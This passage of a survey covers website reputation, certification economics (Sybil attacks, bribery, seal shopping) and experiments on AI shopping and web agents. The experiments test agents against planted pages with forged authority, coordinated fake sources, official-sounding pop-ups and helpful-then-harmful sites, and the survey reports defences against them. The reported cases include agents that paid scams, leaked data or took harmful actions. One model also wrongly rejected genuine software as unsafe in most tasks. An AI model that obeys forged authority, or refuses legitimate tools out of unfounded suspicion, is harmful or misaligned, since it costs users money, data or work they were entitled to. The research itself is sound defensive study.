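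Other methods treat trust as a flow through pipes. A site's score is the largest amount of trust that could flow to it from the trusted site, which the method calculates separately for each site. Cheng and Friedman distinguished two kinds of resistance to Sybil attacks: no fake can score higher than the attacker did before, and no fake can overtake a site that was ahead of the attacker. Loiseau says the flow method has only the first, whereas Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) say in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that it has both. PathRank, a related method in Loiseau's slides, has both.

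Stannat and colleagues also identify a weakness that matters more for shops. A fraudster whose site has earned a decent score under the flow method can place a thousand fakes behind it. The method measures the flow to each site separately, so each fake can score as well as the original. No single fake gains an unfair advantage, but the fraudster now has a thousand shops with acceptable scores. PageRank limits this trick because its scores add up to 100 percent, so the fakes must share whatever trust reaches them.

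### Operators who can abandon a domain

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue in *Dissociative Identity* (May 2026) that reputation cannot govern AI agents. They say that for reputation to improve behaviour, the rated party must keep its identity, be harmed by losing its good name, and be unable to take a new name easily. Agents fail these tests because an operator can delete a disgraced agent and start an identical one in seconds, which they call clean-slate laundering. They also describe an operator who keeps an agent's name but changes the model or instructions behind it. The paper is about ratings of agents, but some of its conditions also apply to websites.

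Website operators can both abandon a domain that has a bad record and buy an old domain with a good record to turn it into a fake shop. How much a bad rating hurts an operator depends on how much more an established name earns than a new one. Suppose an honest shop would lose $2,000 a month for six months while it rebuilt its trade under a new name. If cheating a customer out of $500 were certain to force this change of name, the shop would lose $12,000 to gain $500. The operator of a week-old fake shop would lose little more than the registration fee. The argument therefore holds for the throwaway shop that imitated ALDI, but not for ALDI itself.

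A rating can also protect customers without punishing anybody. Hu and colleagues describe reputation as both a source of information and a means of punishment. Once a fake shop is on a blocklist, agents that use the list avoid it, even if its operator feels no loss. How much this helps depends on how quickly the shop is listed. At Google Safe Browsing's average delay of 4.5 days, a site that took money at a steady rate for nine days would already have half its takings by the time it was listed.

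Hu and colleagues also consider the objection that a rater could hold the human operator responsible. They accept that this works while the operator is identifiable, but expect it to fail as people delegate more to agents and some agents end up with no responsible owner. Most web shops still have an identifiable operator, because somebody receives the customers' money. A rating attached to the company or bank account that receives the money would probably be harder to escape than one attached to a domain, but it would not protect against a fraudster who can easily set up new companies.

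Hu and colleagues overstate two of the theorems they rely on. Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation survives, with some loss, when participants can freely take new names, but Hu and colleagues write that they proved it collapses. The second theorem rules out only symmetric Sybil-proof reputation functions, but Hu and colleagues write that it rules out all of them for agents. Both corrections favour website ratings, as long as the rater makes newcomers earn their standing and starts from sites it has reason to trust.

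### A certificate that reveals nothing

The discussion so far has assumed that the rater is honest and only the websites cheat. But certifiers are usually paid by the shops they approve, which changes what they want to reveal.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier. Suppose the quality of sellers' goods, meaning their worth to a buyer, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each seller knows the quality of its own goods and cannot change it. Buyers cannot see quality, so they pay what they expect the goods to be worth. The certifier can measure quality exactly and announces in advance what it will charge and what it will reveal.

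The certifier can charge 0.5 and give the same certificate to every seller who pays. Buyers expect every seller to have a certificate, so they assume a seller without one has the lowest possible quality and offer nothing. They pay a certified seller 0.5, the average quality. Each seller therefore pays 0.5 to receive 0.5 and does no better by refusing. The certifier collects all the value in the market without giving buyers any information about quality.

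The certifier would earn less if the certificate stated each seller's exact quality. Weaker sellers would go without one, and buyers would pay them the average quality of uncertified sellers. A seller would then buy the certificate only if its quality was at least twice the fee. The best fee would be 0.25, which sellers with a quality above 0.5 would pay, so the certifier would earn an average of 0.125 per seller instead of 0.5. With the uninformative certificate, buyers pay 0.5 for goods worth 0.5 on average, so they are not fooled. Good sellers lose the most, because a seller with a quality of 0.9 gets the same price as one with a quality of 0.1 and hands all of it to the certifier.

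Here every seller offers something of value. If some goods did harm, the certifier would want to exclude them. Suppose quality runs from −0.5 to 1. If the certifier approved everybody, it could charge only the average quality, 0.25. If it rejected everything below zero, it could charge the remaining two thirds 0.5 each, an average of 0.33 across all sellers. A monopoly certifier therefore has a reason to keep out fraudsters, but no reason to distinguish an excellent shop from one that is barely acceptable. An agent choosing between two certified shops could not tell from the certificates which was better.

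The certifier's power also depends on buyers assuming the worst of sellers without a certificate. That assumption would be unreasonable on today's web, where many honest shops have no certificate. But if the main agents bought only from certified shops, an uncertified shop would have no agent customers, whatever anybody believed about it. The certifier could then charge for access to the market while revealing very little about the shops. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

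### When a certifier refuses a bribe

Competition looks less attractive once a shop can offer the certifier a bribe. Suppose a fraudulent shop offers an amount b for a seal it does not deserve. An honest certifier earns a profit of π in each period. If it takes the bribe, somebody exposes it with probability q, after which nobody trusts its seals and it earns nothing. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar earned next period, so if δ is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents to the certifier now.

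All the certifier's future honest profits are then worth δπ/(1−δ) today. Taking the bribe puts them at risk with probability q, so the certifier refuses as long as the bribe is no larger than the expected loss:

b ≤ qδπ/(1−δ)

With q = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and π = 100, the future profits are worth 900, and a one-in-ten chance of losing them is an expected loss of 90. The certifier therefore refuses any bribe up to 90. The limit is the same if it plans to take a bribe in every period, because it faces the same gain and the same risk each time. But if ten shops each offer 10, and taking all the bribes carries no more risk of exposure than taking one, the certifier accepts them because the total of 100 exceeds the limit.

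Now suppose five certifiers share the market equally. Each earns 20 per period, so each has only 180 in future profits to lose, and the limit falls to 18. Each would resist a bribe of 90 only if the chance of exposure rose from 10 to 50 percent. Price competition would reduce their profits and lower the limit further.

Strausz (2005) modelled this problem more fully in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*. He found that honest certification requires high prices, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge, because a certifier with little future profit has little reason to refuse a bribe. He also found that honesty is easier for a large certifier, so the market tends towards a single one. Low fees and a choice of certifiers, which usually benefit customers, can therefore make certifiers more likely to accept bribes.

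This argument for concentration depends on how agents use the seals. If each of the five certifiers has its own fifth of the agents, a fake seal from one of them reaches only a fifth of the customers. A fraudster will offer about a fifth as much for it, so splitting the market changes little. But if every agent accepts a seal from any of the five, one fake seal reaches all the customers. The fraudster can still offer 90, and he needs only one certifier that will accept an offer above 18.

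It also assumes that exposure ruins the certifier. A small certifier would probably lose its customers after a scandal, but agents that depend on a dominant one may have no alternative. If exposure cost the monopolist only a third of its future profits, its limit would fall from 90 to 30. Agents can therefore make a monopolist more honest by being ready to stop using it.

### Shopping for a seal

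A fraudulent shop may be able to get a seal without bribing anybody, simply by applying to several certifiers. Suppose five honest certifiers each approve a bad shop by mistake 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A bad shop that applies to all five has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one seal (1 − 0.9⁵). It can then display that seal without mentioning the refusals.

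Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled this behaviour among firms that sell bonds. A firm can see each rating before paying for it and buy only the most favourable ones. Agencies have a reason to be generous, because a strict agency loses the sale. Some investors allow for this, while others take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues found that competition between agencies can make the market less efficient by giving firms more ratings to choose from. Ratings are also more likely to be inflated when more investors are trusting, and during booms, when an agency risks less by exaggerating.

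The model assumes that firms pay for the ratings and can hide the ones they dislike, and that some buyers do not notice. An agent that accepts any seal it recognises resembles the model's trusting investors. An agent that asked all five certifiers directly would see the refusals if the certifiers published them. Lizzeri's certifiers reveal more under competition because buyers know exactly what each certificate means, whereas in the credit-rating model some buyers do not. Field experiments can test whether certifiers respond to payment and competition as these models predict.

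### One rater or five

Even an honest rater makes mistakes, and a mistake harms a shop more when every agent uses the same rater. Suppose a rater wrongly blocks 1 percent of honest shops. Five agents could all use that rater, or each could use a different rater with the same error rate and independent mistakes. For 100,000 honest shops, the expected results are as follows.

| | One shared rater | Five independent raters |
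|---|---|---|
| Blocked by no agent | 99,000 | 95,099 |
| Blocked by exactly one agent | 0 | 4,803 |
| Blocked by two, three or four agents | 0 | 98 |
| Blocked by all five agents | 1,000 | Practically none |
| Total blocks, counting each agent separately | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A user's agent wrongly avoids 1 percent of honest shops either way, so the user notices no difference. With independent raters, nearly five times as many shops are wrongly blocked by at least one agent, but almost all of them keep the other four. With a shared rater, 1,000 shops lose every customer who buys through an agent. If losing a fifth of those customers is an inconvenience and losing all of them ends the business, the shared rater does far more damage with the same number of mistakes. However, a shop blocked by a shared rater can regain all those customers with a single successful appeal.

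A shared rater is also a more valuable target. A fraudster can test versions of a fake shop until one passes, and that version then reaches the users of all five agents. If each agent had its own rater, he would have to get past all five to reach the same users.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a ranking can also do harm when nobody attacks it. In their model, two firms hire from the same group of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with a common algorithm or with its own evaluator, who is less accurate but makes independent mistakes. One firm hires its favourite, and the other then hires its favourite among those left. Both firms can prefer the algorithm even though their combined hires would have been better if both had used their own evaluators. With a shared ranking, the second firm takes the next applicant on the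 list, whereas its own evaluator would judge the remaining applicants independently.

This result depends on scarcity, because once one firm hires an applicant, the other can't. A second-hand television may be scarce in the same way, but a shop with plenty of stock can sell to the users of all five agents. The theorem is therefore only weak evidence against a shared website rating. The false-block arithmetic does not depend on scarcity.

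This depends on the raters being independent, which is hard to achieve. Raters with different names may buy the same data or scan sites in the same way. Suppose half of each rater's false blocks came from a source shared by all the raters and the other half were its own errors. About 500 of the 100,000 honest shops would then be blocked by all five agents, compared with almost none if the raters were fully independent. An agent developer who wants a second opinion therefore needs to know where each rater gets its evidence.

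Agents could also require seals from several certifiers, such as at least three of the five. A fraudster would then have to bribe three certifiers, which at a limit of 18 each would cost him more than 54, compared with just over 18 when any one seal is enough. Shopping for seals would also be much harder, because a bad shop that each certifier approves by mistake 10 percent of the time would get three or more seals less than 1 percent of the time. If each certifier wrongly rejected 1 percent of honest shops, only about one honest shop in 100,000 would fail to get three seals. Requiring all five would raise the price of bribery to 90, as with the monopolist, but almost 5 percent of honest shops would then fail. Honest shops would also have to pay at least three fees. The figures for mistaken approvals and rejections again assume that certifiers err independently.

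## Experiments in which agents meet forged authority and fake seals

Several research groups have tested whether false signs of trustworthiness change what agents recommend and do. They build the deceptive pages themselves so they can add or remove a claim of authority and observe the effect. The results vary greatly between models and also depend on the agent's task. An agent asked to judge a website is much harder to deceive than one halfway through a purchase.

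### False sources in search results

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as search agents. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer software, such as which supplements to take for diabetes. Each model answered every question seven times, once with ordinary search results and six times with a planted page among them, of a different kind each time. This made 308 cases per model, 264 of them with an attack. The planted pages promoted a product or service that the researchers had invented. An attack counted as successful if the agent recommended that product or service, even with a caveat such as advice to consult a professional.

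No model recommended the invented products with ordinary results. With planted pages, the attack success rate ranged from 0.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, and it also varied with the kind of page.

| What the attacker planted | Average over 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text giving the agent instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text posing as evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
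| A search summary that does not match its page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages in false agreement | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A page with forged authority and two pages citing it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

A page with forged authority might look like a study from a research institute. In the false agreement attack, three pages of different kinds, apparently by different people, recommend the same product without mentioning each other. The last attack combines the two methods. A review cites the page with forged authority, and a forum post cites both.

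Hidden instructions almost never worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to refuse commands found in web pages, but not to reject false evidence. A fake trust seal is false evidence that contains no instructions, so a filter for instructions has no basis for removing it.

The attacks with three pages also took up more of the search results, which alone could explain their success. To check this, the researchers varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating the same authoritative page two or three times made little difference. Adding different pages that agreed with each other raised the success rate from 39 percent with one page to 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Moving the pages up or down the results had no clear effect.

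A different page by a different author seems to give an agent independent evidence, which a second copy of the same page does not. But one person can write all the pages under different names, which is a Sybil attack on what the agent reads. An agent that checks a shop's seal by searching for other praise of the shop can be fooled this way.

Chen and colleagues found that a cautionary prompt helped somewhat. It ranked sources by type, told the agent to check whether domains were authentic and required two or three independent sources for a claim. With the prompt, the overall attack success rate fell from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. But the prompt did not help Gemini 3 Flash against forged authority with citations, where the attack success rate was 65.9 percent without it and 68.2 percent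 with it. Three planted pages can satisfy a requirement for three sources if the agent cannot tell that they have the same author.

The software around the model also affects how often it is deceived. Running the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, raised the rate at which one page with forged authority deceived Gemini 3 Flash from 27.3 to 59.1 percent of cases, and lowered the rate for the other two models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that resists false authority in one product will resist it in another. The experiment did not isolate which part of OpenClaw caused the changes.

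These rates probably understate the attackers' influence. When forged authority with citations failed to win a recommendation, it still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15 percent of cases. Asking a model to check its own answer may not reveal the problem. On the software questions, models rated the credibility of their misled answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that did not know about the attack rated the same answers at 0.30.

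### Rejecting genuine software

The two most resistant models seem to have resisted the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other pages. The attacks deceived GPT-5.4 mini in only 2 of 264 cases. It searched less often, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on existing knowledge. Such knowledge helps an agent choose between established password managers but is little use for judging a shop that opened last month.

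In a smaller test, the researchers described ten high-stakes tasks, such as running a payroll, and asked the two models which add-on, or "skill", to install in OpenClaw. With ordinary search results, GPT-5.4 mini gave a suitable answer every time. Claude never gave a useful one, and in eight of the ten cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe, although they were genuine. The researchers then planted three pages recommending a skill that did not exist. Claude refused it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended it every time and supplied the installation command.

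No attack on Claude succeeded, but it also wrongly blocked OpenClaw in most cases. The problem may be narrow, because Claude did not reject the genuine product in any of 11 similar checks on another assistant and ordinary developer tools. It also stopped rejecting OpenClaw when the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the skill only read information, although it still gave no useful answer in three of them. A reliable register of genuine skills could in principle have corrected both models, but neither had one.

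### Official wording in the middle of a task

A search agent that believes a false authority gives bad advice, but a web agent may immediately act on the false information. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *ScamWorld*, tested this in *When Bots Take the Bait* with an attack they call AgentBait. They used five open-source programs for building web agents, all running on GPT-4o, and gave them 500 tasks involving shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email. Each page contained a deceptive request, such as a pop-up asking for personal details that the task did not require.

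The agents complied in 67.5 percent of cases. When the request seemed to come from a trusted body, such as a bank or a government agency, they complied in 75.8 percent. Requests disguised as the next step of the task worked equally well. False urgency was less effective, with agents complying in 62.6 percent of cases.

To measure how much the claim of authority contributed, the researchers removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" and left the rest of the page unchanged. The attack success rate fell by an average of 14.3 percent. The largest fall, 30.8 percent, was for a program called Agent-E. On one page, Agent-E logged compliance with government regulations as its reason for carrying out the request. After the word "government" was removed, it logged for the same task that it should not disclose personal information.

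The wording therefore had an effect, although most of the attacks worked without it. The result applies only loosely to trust seals, because the supposed authority in these tests demanded something, while a seal only vouches for the shop. GPT-4o is also old by the standards of late 2026.

### Sites that help first and cheat later

Forged authority can be more persuasive if the site has already been useful. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built sites that gave an agent several pieces of correct advice, which it could verify, and then presented a harmful action as a necessary final step. They tested three coding agents, which write software and operate business systems, in 56 simulated workplace tasks. The harmful actions included sending out confidential data, deleting files and signing a document for the company. Every task could be completed without them.

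The attack worked in 48 of the 56 tasks against Codex with GPT-5.5, in 38 against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and in 34 against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. Each agent faced each task up to twice, and the attack counted as successful if it worked once, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower.

After five pieces of correct advice, the attack success rate rose from 25.0 to 85.7 percent for Codex and from 37.5 to 67.9 percent for ZCode. Xu and colleagues say that this resembles trust in its effects, but they do not claim that a model trusts a website as a person would.

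The sites also carried invented logos and claims to be "official" or "certified", which makes this one of the few experiments to include something like a fake certificate. Removing this branding reduced the rate from 85.7 to 29.0 percent for Codex and from 67.9 to 43.0 percent for ZCode. But removing any one of the sites' other persuasive features, such as false deadlines or references to company policy, also reduced the rate substantially. The features evidently reinforced each other, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm was due to the branding alone.

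This kind of fraud is hard for a rater to detect. A reputation score based on past behaviour, such as the one the DeepMind paper suggests, would have shown nothing wrong with the site until the last step. A certifier that inspected the site before then would have found accurate and useful advice. If the site used cloaking, it might keep its good rating even after the last step.

### Recognising a scam and paying it anyway

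Wu and colleagues also gave the *ScamWorld* agents tasks on 53 legitimate sites, rebuilt in the same way as the scam sites, to test whether careful agents were simply refusing to act. In a separate run, they asked the agents whether a website was legitimate or a scam instead of giving them a task.

| Model | Scam succeeded during an errand | Agent stopped and warned the user | Agent recognised the scam when asked | Agent called a legitimate site a scam when asked | Agent completed the errand on a legitimate site |
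|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 2% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 6% | 100% |

The agents identified 97 percent of the scam sites when asked directly, but during errands they stopped and warned the user in only 75 percent of cases. When asked, they also recognised 95 percent of the sites that had deceived them during an errand. This suggests that a model's ability to recognise scams poorly predicts how it will behave while shopping. The agents may not have known the sites were scams when they paid, however, because being asked can itself make them suspicious.

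Part of the difference comes from how agents interpret the user's request. Many agents that paid cited the request as their reason, while most that refused said the same request did not authorise the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

Agents were also much more careful with secrets than with money. Scams that asked for a payment succeeded in 28 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. A rating would therefore help most with ordinary-looking shops that ask for an ordinary payment.

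The one-sentence warning in the user's request had its largest effect on payments. For the three models that received it, the share of payment scams that succeeded fell from 34 to 2 percent. The warning interfered with legitimate errands almost only for Qwen3.8 Flash, which completed 49 of 53, while Kimi K3 completed all 53 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 52. But 53 sites are too few to measure rare mistakes. If a warning made an agent reject one honest shop in a hundred, this experiment could easily miss it, even though that would be a great many shops across the whole web.

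Reminding agents of the stakes did not work as well. When the researchers told the same three models that their payments were real and irreversible, 77 cases changed from a successful scam to a warning, but 61 changed the other way.

### Fake seals as evidence against a site

Many of the rebuilt scam sites displayed invented reviews, licences, seals or company teams. For 80 of them, Wu and colleagues counted how often an agent mentioned these fake signals when asked to judge the site. Depending on the model, agents cited fake licences and seals 66 to 92 percent of the time, and fake reviews 74 to 96 percent of the time. The agents named the method of fraud on only 33 to 51 percent of the sites.

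An agent that was judging a site thus usually noticed the seals and treated them as reasons for suspicion. When the fake signals were removed during errands, successful scams rose by 5 percentage points and warnings fell by 5, although neither change was large enough to rule out chance. If the seals had any effect, they seem to have made the scams easier to spot.

Differences between the tests may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the effect official wording had in the other experiments. A bank's name attached to a demand gives the agent a reason to comply, whereas a row of unexplained badges at the bottom of a page looks like decoration. The models in *ScamWorld* are also much newer than GPT-4o.

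The experiment's design may also explain the result. Some fake trust signals appeared only on the scam sites, so in the experiment they were a good indication of fraud. An agent that distrusted every seal would do well in *ScamWorld*, but on the real web it would penalise honest shops that had paid for a genuine one. To test whether agents can tell genuine seals from fake ones, a researcher would have to put genuine seals on honest sites and copies of them on scam sites.

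### Giving agents a way to check

*ScamWorld* includes the closest experiment to a test of an agent with access to ratings. In one variant, two models could consult website-verification services but never did. In the 80 episodes that the researchers could match with ordinary runs, the scams' success rate rose by only 1 percentage point, which is unsurprising because the agents had received no new information.

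The test therefore does not show how useful a rating would have been, but the agents' other behaviour suggests why they looked nothing up. Most agents decided from what was already on the screen and seldom investigated even the site they were on. In the main experiment, a scam succeeded in 492 cases, and the agent opened a page of terms, reviews, contact details or company information in only 13 of them. Agents that issued a warning were not much more thorough, opening such a page in 88 of 1,700 cases.

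Agents do look things up when their task is to investigate. *ScamFerret* (2025) had language models judge whether websites were scams and let them choose their tools. GPT-4 retrieved the domain's registration record in 99.5 percent of cases, and its explanations often mentioned that a domain was new. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini, only opened the page and read the text.

*ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) gave the model Qwen3.5-27B detailed instructions, a browser and web search so that it could investigate sites at length. Of 728 sites that victims had reported as scams, the model identified 80.9 percent as scams, called 5.8 percent legitimate and reached no conclusion on the rest. It wrongly flagged 34 of 1,200 legitimate sites, or 2.8 percent. The paper's example of such a mistake is a new business with a recent domain, few reviews and a sparse website, the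 kind of shop that also gets a low history-based score.

The investigation took a median of 3 minutes 19 seconds and 17 tool calls per site. A user might accept that for an expensive television but not for every shop in a price comparison. Kaur and colleagues then trained a smaller system that worked at least four times faster than comparable agents and was more than 96 percent accurate, so the time needed for checking may not be an obstacle for long.

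Existing ratings may add little to such a check. The researchers asked two experienced scam analysts to judge 60 sites by hand. The analysts reported that ScamAdviser and VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security companies, were of limited use. The services often returned an inconclusive or harmless verdict on sites that the analysts then had to investigate themselves. This is the opinion of only two people, but it suggests that an agent could make every lookup its developer asks for and still learn little.

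### Lists that agents can rely on

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents running on seven models would enter passwords and other account details on fake login pages. The test used 15 fictional services, each with a genuine page and imitations. In some cases the user gave the agent a web address and asked it to sign in. When the researchers gave agents the services' real domains and told them to verify the destination, most models leaked fewer details to the fake pages and also refused fewer genuine ones.

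This combination is unusual, because most of the other protections tested reduced leaks by making agents abandon legitimate work as well. A good list can help with both errors, since it gives the agent a reason to proceed as well as a reason to stop. However, the conditions were ideal, because the list was complete and correct and the agent had it from the start. An employer could supply a similar list for the services its staff use, but no rater has a complete list of honest shops.

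Agents that avoided a false site did not always reach the genuine one. Ahmed and colleagues sent agents 768 phishing messages about real tasks, such as paying a bill the user owed. The genuine address was available in the agent's records or in an earlier email. Depending on the model, agents ignored the false link and completed the task at the genuine address in 0 to 27.7 percent of cases. If a rating blocks a fake shop, the agent still has to find a real one, and these results suggest that developers should not assume it will.

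Xu and colleagues tested a defence against their helpful but dishonest sites in which the agent had to confirm, before a sensitive action, that the relevant identifier appeared in a trusted registry. The attack success rate fell from 67.9 to 12.5 percent for ZCode and from 85.7 to 17.9 percent for Codex. The agents completed nearly as many of their legitimate tasks as before.

This simple check was a large improvement, but 7 of 56 attacks still succeeded against ZCode and 10 of 56 against Codex. Xu and colleagues explain that an entry in the registry does not mean that anyone has authorised the action. Certificates have the same limit, since a certified shop can add a charge that the user never agreed to. The researchers' own defence also checked whether the action came from the user or the company's rules, whether the task required it and whether the company's permissions allowed it. It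 stopped every attack and left all the tasks achievable, but they tested it only on the attack they had designed it for.

Authenticated authority may make an agent less careful. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), which examined how AI agents respond to claims from other agents, Claude was 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim when it came with authenticated authority. The increase for true claims was similar, so Claude became more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones. The experiment combined proof of identity with delegated authority, and a later experiment in the same paper found no consistent effect from labels showing where a claim came from. If agents reacted to website certificates in the same way, a genuine certificate would make them more compliant with every certified shop, including dishonest ones.

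### From test pages to the open web

Most of these experiments take the agent directly to the deceptive page. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker's page already appears in the search results, and the agents in *ScamWorld* start on the scam site. On the open web, search engines and blocklists would remove some of these pages, though far from all, before an agent reached them.

Xu and colleagues partly tested this assumption. They published the helpful pages from their 56 tasks on public domains, without the harmful final step, and let one agent search the web normally. It found the intended page in 46 tasks and followed the advice in 43. In the ten tasks where it didn't find the page, existing pages with similar titles ranked higher. The same people wrote the tasks and the pages, and specialised workplace questions have few competing answers. Getting a new shop to rank well in a search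 for televisions would be much harder, unless its owner bought an advertisement, as the owner of the fake ALDI shop did.

The pages are partly artificial. Wu and colleagues added a sign of fraud to about half of the scam sites because the collected copies lacked one, as many real scams reveal nothing until after payment. Agents would probably do worse against such scams, and a rater with complaints from earlier customers might know something that no page displays. In the AgentBait study, Wu, Hong and colleagues repeated some of their attacks on copies of 26 real websites. Fewer attacks succeeded, but mainly because the agents had trouble operating the more complicated pages.

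Newer models are not always harder to deceive. The helpful but dishonest sites deceived GLM-5.3-Flash in 67.9 percent of tasks, but the older GLM-5.1 in 25.0 percent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the older model checking more and acting less readily. Many of the models in these studies are also the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. In the search experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was deceived in 12.5 percent of cases, while the larger Sonnet 4.6 was never deceived. Shoppers using a free product may not know which version it runs on.

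The largest gap is that none of these experiments showed an agent a genuine score from a working rater and measured whether it changed the agent's decision. The AgentBait researchers built a protective program that could call outside services to check a link, but they left that function off because their test pages existed only on their own computers. Simulated markets come closer to such a test, because researchers can attach a badge to one product and leave it off an identical one.

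## Experiments in simulated markets with badges and seller ratings

In a mock shop, researchers can put a badge on a product in some trials and leave it off in others, so they can attribute any difference in sales to the badge. Larger simulations add competing sellers and ratings from earlier buyers. Agents in these experiments reacted strongly to a shop's own badge but made less use of seller records that would have warned them of fraud.

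### A badge from the shop itself

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES and showed AI agents a page of eight similar products, such as toothpastes. The agents had to buy one for a typical person with no particular requirements. The researchers shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and added tags at random. An "Overall Pick" badge meant the shop recommended the product, and a "Sponsored" tag marked an advertisement.

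They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which economists use to study choices among several options. The model gives each product a score, V:

V = position effect + tag effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The probability that an agent chooses a product is e^V, where V is the product's score, divided by the sum of e^V for all eight products. A badge that adds β to a product's score therefore multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick badge added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.89. A product with a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The badge raises the odds to 0.321, or a 24.3 percent chance.

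The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

| Model | With "Overall Pick" badge | With a rating 0.1 higher | With "Sponsored" tag | With "Overall Pick" badge in a text-only feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 15.4% | 8.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 20.3% | 8.0% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 72.7% |

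In the text-only feed, the agents received a list of product data without pictures or page layout. The badge had an even larger effect there, so its influence does not depend on how it looks.

By the model's estimates, a seller on the shop page who had the badge could charge 65 percent more without losing sales when the shopper was GPT-4.1, 92 percent more when it was Claude Sonnet 4 and 138 percent more when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had assigned the badge at random, so it carried no information about quality. The agents could not know this, and a real shop may have good reasons for its recommendations, so some response was sensible. But few shoppers would want to pay almost double for an unexplained recommendation.

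The badge's effect depended heavily on the user's instructions. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and said that the user was price sensitive, the badge had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 on the shop page. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to only about 13 percent. The badge seems to matter most when the user has given the agent little other guidance.

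### Newer models and clearer requests

The models in the table date from 2025. A later poster under the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It describes the same pattern, in which the shop's recommendation helps a product and a sponsored tag hurts it, but does not give the size of either effect.

A test of more recent models suggests that badges have little influence when the user asks for something specific. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces in which exactly one product best met each request, then added eight common ways of steering customers towards other products. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6 percent of cases without the steering and 17.3 percent with it.

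The researchers also tested each method separately on GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting. Without steering, the model always bought the best product. Sponsored placement lowered its success rate to 63.3 percent, and biased search rankings to 75 percent. Trust signals, meaning ratings, reviews or badges that made certain products look more credible, were among five methods that each lowered it by 1.7 to 10 percentage points. With all eight methods active, more reasoning raised the success rate from 51.7 to 90 percent.

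Placement can also outweigh an agent's tendency to avoid ads. The ACES agents avoided sponsored products in equal positions, but real advertisers pay for better positions. When Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results, its purchases rose from 0 to 48 in 60 trials. A shop without a badge may therefore gain more from buying an ad than from forging a seal.

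The size of a badge's effect is hard to judge from how often agents choose the product. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave agents pairs of matched products and added a sentence of praise to one, such as a claim that experts recommended it. They then raised its price until agents chose it only half the time. Six kinds of claim or wording each led agents to choose the praised product at least 95 percent of the time at equal prices, but the price increase that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Agents could likewise choose a product with a seal nearly every time over an identical offer without one, yet switch if the other offer were slightly discounted. Most of the models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o.

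### Invented awards and reviews

A seller can also invent a recommendation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. Customer agents searched for a business, asked about its services and paid. In some runs, a restaurant's description included invented awards, including a Michelin listing. In others, it included invented customer reviews and a claim to be the top-rated restaurant in the city.

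The manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the false awards and reviews, although Gemini was more vulnerable to a strong prompt injection. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid the manipulators more often, and false awards and reviews worked particularly well on the last two, which are smaller models. Models differed similarly in the search experiments with forged authority, where some were never deceived and others often were.

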